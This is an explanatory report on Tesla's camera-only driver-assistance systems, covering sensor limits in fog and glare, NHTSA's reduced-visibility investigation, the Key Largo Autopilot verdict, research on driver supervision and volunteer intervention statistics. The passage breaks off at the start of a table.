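Lidar times pulses of laser light to build a 3D map of points, usually accurate to a few centimetres. It emits its own light, so it works at night. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar.

| Sensor | Measures directly | In a low sun | In thick fog or dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Can lose objects near the sun | Loses contrast with distance |
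| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Works normally | Loses little |
| Lidar | Distance in each direction | Mostly works | Loses light both ways and picks up false echoes |

### Distance from pictures

The simplest way to get the distance to a point on the road from a picture is to measure how far below the horizon it appears. On a flat road, nearer points appear lower. If the camera is *H* metres above the road and has a focal length of *f* pixels, a point *Z* metres ahead appears *y* = *fH*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, so *Z* = *fH*/*y*. For a camera 1.4 metres up with a focal length of 1,400 pixels, the point where a car's tyres touch the road is 39 pixels below the horizon when the car is 50 metres away and 20 pixels below at 100 metres.

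A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1.3 metres at 50 metres and about 5 metres at 100 metres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. A bump that tips the camera by 0.04 degrees shifts the picture by one pixel. On a hill, the distance formula fails unless the software accounts for the slope.

Software can check the result against other cues. Most cars are about 1.8 metres wide, so a car that looks narrow is probably far away. As the Tesla moves, nearby objects shift across the picture faster than distant ones. The software can also estimate the time to a collision without knowing the distance. If the car ahead is *w* pixels wide and growing by *w*′ pixels a second, the gap will close in *w*/*w*′ seconds at the current speed. If a Tesla is doing 30 metres per second (67 mph) and a stationary car is 100 metres ahead, *w* is about 25 pixels and *w*′ about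 7.6, which gives the correct answer of 3.3 seconds.

A neural network can learn to combine such cues from examples in which the distance is known. In good light, its distance estimates can be accurate enough for driving, and Tesla's driverless Robotaxis rely on them within their mapped zones. But all these cues depend on visible edges, such as the bottom of a tyre or the side of a car, which fog and glare hide.

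### How far a car can see in fog

Fog reduces contrast by a constant proportion for each metre of distance. After *d* metres the share that remains is e^(−σ*d*), where σ depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, so σ is about 3/*V*. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera's picture.

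Fog also weakens lidar, whose light has to cross the fog twice. About 5% of the light survives the trip to a car 50 metres away and back, and 0.25% at 100 metres. Lidar makes up part of the loss by concentrating its light and by timing the echoes, which can separate a solid object from the haze in front of it. Radar does much better because its wavelength is more than a hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through with little loss.

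Lidar and radar help with different problems, though people who argue over cameras often treat them as one alternative. Either can detect a car that sun glare hides from a camera, but radar is far more useful in thick fog or dust.

A car that relies only on cameras can still drive safely in fog if it slows down enough. A car that takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If its cameras can't pick out a stopped car until it is 50 metres away, its maximum safe speed is about 18 metres per second (40 mph). Careful human drivers also slow down when they can't see as far. But the car has to detect that its range has dropped to 50 metres, and software that only lists the objects it has found gives much the same output for an obscured road as for an empty one.

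### Tesla takes out the radar

Tesla removed the forward radar from its cars in May 2021, calling the camera-only design Tesla Vision, and dropped the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), some Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing the radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them.

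Musk explained his reasoning in private messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, who later published them. He agreed that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information now that the cameras had improved, so a car would be safer without it. Lambert pointed him to high-definition radars that were already available and got no reply on that point. Electrek now describes these messages as an admission that radar plus cameras is safer, but Musk conceded this only for high-resolution radar and thought the radar he could fit made the car worse.

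When Tesla stopped using radar, its cars lost a sensor that still works when the camera picture is poor. As it made the change, Tesla built software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to existing and new cars in an update.

### What NHTSA found

The agency set out its findings in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. It counts nine crashes, seven of them from reports under the Standing General Order or from the media, and two from Tesla. One person died and one was injured. (E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* gives two injuries, but NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents and one injured person.)

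In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred", or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA made this last finding only about the additional crashes, but Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies it to all the crashes under review.

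The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla does not expect that it would have changed the other six. The claim is weak even for the three it may have affected, because a warning can affect a crash without preventing it.

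The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The agency also had six more recent incidents to analyse. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system.

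These findings don't give a crash rate, and people without driver assistance also crash in glare and fog. NHTSA has since asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onwards, but a fair comparison would also need the miles driven in poor visibility. The nine crashes are better evidence of how the system fails than of how often. They happened in ordinary conditions, and the software that should have warned the drivers did so late or not at all.

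NHTSA has since narrowed the defect it alleges. Its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The engineering analysis defines it as the degradation detection system's failure to recognise the problem and warn the driver. Tesla could address a complaint about warnings with a software update, without adding a sensor to any car.

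### Warnings that come too often or too late

A system could catch every case of camera impairment by warning all the time, so the hard part is catching them without raising many false alarms. Suppose the cameras are impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 1,000 minutes, it will give about one correct warning and ten false ones. A driver who learns that most warnings are false is likely to ignore the correct ones too.

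Engineers can raise the threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more real hazards. If the car brakes or slows in response to a false alarm, it can also endanger the traffic behind. NHTSA had received complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. On 2 July 2026 it closed its 2022 investigation of 695,000 cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

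NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on the visibility case the same day. One, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any drop in the number of real hazards detected. The agency also wants the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two pieces of Tesla's software, which it calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. With those counts, investigators could see where Tesla set the alarm threshold and how it traded missed hazards against false alarms.

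In 2024, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver who is looking at the road or at a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers growing tired of frequent alarms. NHTSA has asked for the company's reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

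Drivers also form an idea of the system's limits before they set off. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of fifteen public claims implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post whose video said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA was already concerned in its 2024 letter that drivers may not realise they have to decide for themselves whether conditions suit the system.

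### "Radar Saves Us" and the state of the case

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave investigators an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA first named it publicly in the July letter, which also asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes.

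The document's contents are not public. Electrek expects it to contain Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. If Electrek is right, NHTSA could argue that Tesla knew of both the weakness and a remedy, which would be worse for the company than an honest mistake about cameras' abilities. The document could equally cover a few incidents in older cars, or record one side of an internal argument. The strongest reason to take it seriously is that NHTSA's investigators have it and asked for more.

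Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests postponed to 23 September include those about "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, and false braking. Tesla still had to explain the softer alert by 12 August. When NHTSA granted the extension, the engineering analysis was open and the agency had not asked for a recall.

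NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which here would mean by September 2027. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel will consider whether to force a recall, E&E News reports. The public may see little of the evidence. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier answer in the case, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that there is no public version. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions about the March upgrade of the probe, according to a Bloomberg story published by Transport Topics, *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

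### The argument for cameras alone

The most familiar argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so light must carry enough information to drive by. This is a good argument for clear conditions but a weaker one for glare and fog. When the sun is low, a human driver can pull down the visor, lean to one side or shade their eyes with a hand, but a Tesla's cameras are fixed in place. People crash in fog, and a company that wants its cars to be several times safer than human drivers has less reason to accept the limits of human sight.

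Musk's own argument is about conflicting sensors. If the radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the car's software has to choose between them. Favoring the radar too often makes the car brake for bridges and signs, but favoring it too rarely makes the radar useless. Suppose that cameras and radar each miss one hazard in 100 and raise a false alarm at one harmless spot in 100, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a hazard will miss only one hazard in 10,000, but it will brake at nearly two harmless spots in 100, almost twice as many as with one sensor.

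But that arithmetic depends on a crude rule. A network trained on both sensors can learn to rely more on radar in fog and more on cameras near bridges, and a sharper radar raises fewer false alarms. Musk's case was therefore stronger against the radar Tesla removed in 2021 than it is against the imaging radars on sale now.

The cost of extra sensors is easier to judge. Adding a $500 sensor costs $500 million for every million cars, and Tesla sells FSD to owners of ordinary family cars, while a driverless taxi can spread the cost of its sensors over many paid trips a day. Adding radar now would also be awkward for Tesla after its promises to owners about self-driving hardware.

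Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability on an earnings call in April 2025 and said, according to NHTSA's summary, that it eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Ordinary camera electronics turn the sensor's readings into a picture for people, with 256 levels of brightness for each colour. A network that works from the raw readings can use small differences in brightness that such a picture rounds away.

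Suppose a dark car sends 1,000 photons to one pixel, the road beside it sends 1,200 to the next, and scattered sunlight adds 50,000 to both. If the picture divides a range of 100,000 photons into 256 equal steps, each step covers about 390, and the car may disappear into the road. (Real cameras space the steps unevenly, so the loss varies with brightness.) The raw readings keep the difference of 200, but photons arrive at random, and the random variation in that difference is about √(51,000 + 51,200), or 320, which is larger than the difference. Averaging over 100 pixels each of car and road reduces the variation to 32, so the car stands out clearly if it is close enough to cover that many pixels. A distant car may cover only a few. Where sunlight saturates a pixel, the reading holds no detail.

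Photon counting should make glare less of a problem, but Tesla's claim that it "eliminates" glare is hard to believe, and the claim did not cover fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in each crash.

### The argument for a second kind of sensor

A backup sensor helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. Tesla's eight cameras can compensate for each other when mud blocks one of them, or when the sun shines into the front of the car and not the side, but a dust cloud degrades them all at once. Radar fails for different reasons, such as blurred echoes from metal signs, so cameras and radar are much less likely to miss the same hazard in dust. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found, FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, which is what radar detects best. It is much less certain that a basic radar would have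 saved the pedestrian, because people reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do.

A second sensor also helps a car detect when its cameras are failing. If the radar tracks a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras detect nothing there, the disagreement is a sign that the cameras may be failing. A camera-only car can check its images for a loss of contrast or for lane markings that fade out too early, but it has no independent data to compare those images with.

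A camera-only car also has to detect condensation, which can form between the lens and outer cover of a Tesla's cameras in cold or humid weather. Lambert writes that the system sometimes fails to detect it, so the car drives on with blurred vision unless the driver checks the camera feed. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

Tesla could support its side of the dispute with measurements. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect an object and how far away it can identify one in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how many seconds pass between the first sign of trouble, the alert and the handover to the driver. Cameras may be enough even if their detection distance in fog is short, provided the system always recognises this and slows the car. Better performance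 on clear days won't make up for a failure to recognise it.

A Robotaxi without a supervisor has nobody to warn when visibility is poor. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its Texas service copes with bad weather, among other safety questions. Tesla told the agency that all its answers were confidential business information, Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA said federal law restricts what it can publish of material that companies label that way.

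## The driver as the safety backup: the Key Largo crash and its verdict

A customer's Tesla always has a driver it can warn, unlike a Robotaxi with nobody on board to supervise, but that driver adds safety only if they are watching the road when the software makes a mistake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was reaching for his phone on the floor when his Model S, with Autopilot engaged, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and awarded $243 million against the company.

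### What the driver and the car did

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), about five weeks before the verdict. McGee's Autopilot combined Autosteer, which holds the lane, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. On an ordinary road like this one, the cruise control would not exceed 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 mph with Autosteer still on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

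Then he dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated cause. At 62 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in that time, but a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would need about 96 metres to stop. The Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it.

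An attentive driver could have stopped easily. McGee accepted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." He testified that he knew the car would not stop for signs and that watching for them was his job, but he believed it would stop for a parked car.

McGee had ignored Autopilot's warnings before. In the three months he owned the car, it shut him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and switch Autopilot on again. On the final trip he had already received one of these "strikeouts" and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not restrict his use of the system.

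### The verdict and Tesla's case against it

Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and failed to warn drivers adequately. The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot should have refused to work on a road it wasn't designed for, should have watched the driver with a camera, and should have braked for obstacles outside the lane.

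In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and no 2019 car would have stopped while its driver was doing that. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot too, and that switching it off would not have kept him from accelerating. Pressing the accelerator also overrode Autopilot in another fatal crash, in which a Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had floored the pedal, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

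Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was technically possible when the product was made. Tesla pointed out that the plaintiffs had not named a comparable 2019 car with all three missing features. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of them, since it watched the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The third, braking for obstacles outside the lane, was harder to provide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that it would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there and risk being hit from behind.

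Tesla's defense is weaker on where and how drivers could use the system. Its own manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, yet the software allowed it on this two-lane country road. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. It sent these recommendations to six manufacturers, including Tesla, which did not reply. McGee's 23 strikeouts also make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a driver like him.

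The jury put the compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victims. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for extreme recklessness. Bloom had let the punitive claim go to trial because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

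Tesla argues that punitive damages are unlawful in this case because a Florida appeals court ruled them out in 2025 in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what the company calls a materially identical record. If the punitive damages are upheld, Tesla wants them reduced. The table lists the amount at stake in each request.

| Outcome | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
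|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $42.6 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $43 million |
| Compensation cut as Tesla asks, punitive damages no larger | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |

Tesla also objected that jurors had heard about Musk's predictions, other crashes and a dispute over missing data. In October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla over the data, calling its violations "willful" and "deliberate". An outside researcher had retrieved crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

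Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages. Business groups and the conservative Washington Legal Foundation filed in support of Tesla the same day. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury gave the driver the largest share of the blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

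### Why watching is harder than driving

People who steer a car have to look where they are going, because their eyes guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automatic steering breaks this link, and cites an experiment in which drivers were less stable after taking over from it. Drivers who supervise the system also get little practice at handling its mistakes. A driver who sees two dangerous mistakes a year learns the rest of the time that nothing happens when they look away, so their trust grows.

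Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them to in a non-emergency. At McGee's speed, a car would travel 53 metres in 1.9 seconds and more than 700 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but a Level 2 system may not prompt them to take over at all.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of real takeovers. It draws on 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each covering the ten seconds before and after a driver-assistance system switched off. The cars either ran openpilot, an open-source assistance system, or used it to record the manufacturer's own system. Removing planned turns, lane changes and stops left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6% of those involving braking or steering, the driver began to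 act before the system disengaged.

The danger often grew after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This is partly because braking takes time to eliminate a speed difference, but it means a takeover needs to begin well before the last safe moment. The clips include only takeovers that happened, so they can't be used to measure how often drivers should have stepped in but didn't.

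In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people in Munich drive a simulated city commute with a Level 2 system for 25 minutes on each of five days. An eye tracker triggered a warning if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or ten seconds in any thirty. For 22 of them, the system drove without error until late in the fifth drive, when it headed for a construction barricade without slowing while its display still showed that it was active.

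Nineteen of the 22 drivers either didn't intervene or did so only after passing a speed-limit sign about six seconds' drive from the barricade. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who hit the barricade. With so few drivers, the true share who would crash could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%, and people in a simulator don't fear for their lives. Still, these drivers were sober, had a modern monitoring system, and were told before every trip that they were responsible.

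### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

McGee's car monitored his attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could clear these by nudging the wheel. Otherwise the warnings grew louder, and as a last resort the car would slow to a stop and lock the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

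The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, worked with MIT's AgeLab to study how people adapt to Autopilot. They lent a 2020 Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, for a month each. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

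Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond quickly. They also spent more time looking away, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each warning. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, 12 of them from one person. The sample is small, but like McGee's record, it suggests that a few drivers account for much of the worst behaviour.

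Tesla began using the camera above the mirror to check drivers' attention in May 2021, in cars that had one. In 2024 it stopped requiring FSD users to nudge the wheel as long as the camera could see that they were looking ahead. The camera is a better check than the wheel, because a sleeping driver's hand can still weigh on the wheel. But the change also removed a task that kept drivers' hands near the controls, and a camera can't tell whether someone staring at the road is thinking about it. When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems from various carmakers in 2024, it gave 11 of them, including Autopilot and FSD, its lowest grade. Many systems did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take over, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*.

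### The recall that NHTSA is still checking

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in 2021 and led to the recall of two million cars in December 2023, reached much the same conclusion as the Florida plaintiffs. The agency found crashes involving every version of Tesla's hardware in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all. It blamed checks on driver attention that were too weak for a system that steers confidently and is easy to switch on. It also objected to the name Autopilot, noting that other manufacturers generally prefer words such as "assist".

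The recall update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on attention, and it suspended drivers who repeatedly failed them. Mary Cummings, an engineer who testified for the Florida plaintiffs, thought this would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. But Tesla did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

When NHTSA began checking the remedy in April 2024, it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Those crashes show that the update didn't end the problem, but it's impossible to tell whether it reduced the crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Reuters reported that the inquiry was still open in May 2026, after about two years, nearly as long as the investigation that produced the recall.

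### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

On 6 October 2025, at about 9:25 p.m., a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Its driver also died when a Ford pickup hit it from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says Tesla reported to NHTSA that both cars were at zero speed and that driver assistance was verified as engaged.

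The reports don't show why the cars stopped, because Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the road lay within the system's operational design domain. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have stopped the car. The driver may also have fallen asleep or become ill, and the monitoring system may have halted the car at the end of its sequence of warnings. In that last case, the safeguard itself would have left someone in a live freeway lane at night, one of the most dangerous places to stop. A Level 2 system, unlike a Level 4 one, isn't required to find a safe place to stop.

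Electrek connected the reports to the two deaths by matching the details that Tesla left visible. These include the city, month, vehicle and time, which reporters can compare with police accounts, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert calculates that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on Level 2 crashes, nearly 4,000 so far, but Lambert accepts that its drivers probably also cover the most miles with such systems. The redaction is a bigger problem than the number of reports, because outsiders can't tell software failures from driver failures.

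### Texting, and what the names promise

Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk argued that Autopilot would soon need no monitoring. He predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety", and compared the driver to an elevator operator, whom passengers no longer want at the controls. His reasoning holds if the system is far more reliable than a person, but it doesn't help keep drivers attentive until then.

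At the shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk returned to the idea. "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," he said, and he expected to allow it within a month or two, after reviewing the safety statistics. Six months later Reuters found that Tesla had not done so, and Tesla's website still told FSD users to supervise actively. Tesla uses those statistics to claim that FSD is seven times safer than a human driver, but they come from supervised driving, so they don't measure how safe FSD would be if drivers were texting. Nearly every American state also bans texting at the wheel, and a car that lets its driver text would have to be at least Level 3.

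California challenged Tesla over how its names describe that responsibility. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the department first gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. By February 2026 Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the FSD name and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and it avoided the suspension. Buyers are separately suing Tesla over similar claims. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up their class action, arguing that nothing shows they all saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

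How much a name affects behaviour is uncertain. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought an Autopilot car could drive itself. Cummings conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. IIHS surveyed regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that the name ProPILOT Assist suggests a system meant to help drivers rather than replace them. But the three groups also differed in age and sex, which may explain some of the differences in their answers. Even a small share of confused drivers matters in a fleet of millions. McGee, though, knew that his car wasn't self-driving, so a clearer name might not have helped him.

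### Whether better software makes a worse backup

*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of warning signals for drivers, repeats an old worry that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely the person overseeing it is to be able to take over.

That can be true while the car as a whole gets safer, because the crash rate depends on both how often the software makes a critical mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it.

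Suppose the software makes a critical mistake every 500 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once every 500,000 miles. If new software makes a critical mistake only every 5,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 200, the car crashes once every million miles. The crash rate halves even though the driver is five times as likely to miss a mistake. The improvement disappears only if the driver misses at least one in 100.

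The Munich experiment partly supports the idea that reliability weakens supervision. A second group of 23 people drove the same route with a system that announced five limits on each trip and asked them to take over. They trusted the system less, averaging 3.21 on the trust questionnaire against 3.54 for those with the flawless system. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such limits sustain monitoring and improve interventions. However, the groups already differed in trust before their first drive, so the limits can't explain the whole gap.

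Other results from the same experiment are evidence against a steady decline in attention. Drivers of the flawless system looked away from the road about 20% of the time in both the first and last sessions. Their individual glances away seemed to grow longer, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically. IIHS's work with 29 drivers of a Volvo S90 also had mixed results. They ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the assistance on than off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third, which had newer attention reminders and more highway drivers, did not, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

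Design can also keep drivers involved. Tesla's Autosteer switches off when the driver turns the wheel, while some other systems let the driver steer along with the software. Drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). If so, a carmaker could improve its software and still keep drivers engaged, though Tesla has moved towards looser hands-on-wheel requirements.

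Crash records haven't settled the matter. Researchers at IIHS and its sister institute found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented no more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking. This could mean that steadier driving makes up for less attentive supervision, or that partial automation makes little difference either way. Those cars had much simpler software than FSD (Supervised), which drives on city streets and makes far more decisions that a supervisor has to check.

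## How often drivers take over, and which mistakes the system makes

How often drivers have to step in is the most direct public measure of how far FSD (Supervised) is from driving alone. Volunteers have logged their interventions for years, and the average distance between critical ones rose from 177 miles on version 12.3 to 1,750 on version 14.3. The software has probably improved a great deal. But the figures depend heavily on who is driving, which roads they use, and how they judge a near miss, so forecasts based on them differ by many years.

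### What an intervention count measures

The volunteers' project, FSD Community Tracker, counts a disengagement when the driver has to turn the wheel, brake or press the accelerator to correct the car. Tapping the accelerator to prompt a hesitating car doesn't count. A disengagement is critical if it involved a safety issue, such as keeping the car from having an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements over a wrong lane choice or discourtesy to other drivers are non-critical.

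A driver who brakes early never learns whether the car would have braked a second later. On the same trip in the same car, a nervous driver might log three critical interventions and a relaxed driver none.

Drivers also decide when to use the system. If they switch it off before a junction where it has gone wrong before, the software can't fail there, and its record improves. The mix of roads can also change the average distance between interventions. Suppose the software needs a critical intervention from the driver every 800 miles off the highway and every 5,000 miles on it. If 36% of its miles are off the highway, it needs one every 1,730 miles overall. At 42%, it needs one every 1,560 miles, about a tenth less, though the software hasn't changed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the non-highway share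 of FSD miles grew by six percentage points between Tesla's safety reports of November 2025 and October 2026.

Comparisons between versions have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025, when Musk was praising the software's exponential improvement, that the tracker's figure for city driving alone had risen only from 21 to 40 miles per critical intervention. The averages for the older software also included builds from before Tesla moved highway driving to the end-to-end network, which made the new version's gain look larger.

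### The volunteers' figures by version

Elias Martinez runs the tracker. Drivers record problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later, and the site recognises its top contributors every week, according to Fortune (2025). Musk has cited the tracker as proof of progress but does not share Tesla's internal figures.

The tracker had records from 387 volunteers up to June 2026, compared with 1.7 million paying users, according to the blog analysis *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. Volunteers tend to be experienced, enthusiastic drivers in North America. The table gives the results for those who had logged at least 50 miles.

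| Version | Miles per critical intervention | City miles per critical intervention | Drives with a critical intervention | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
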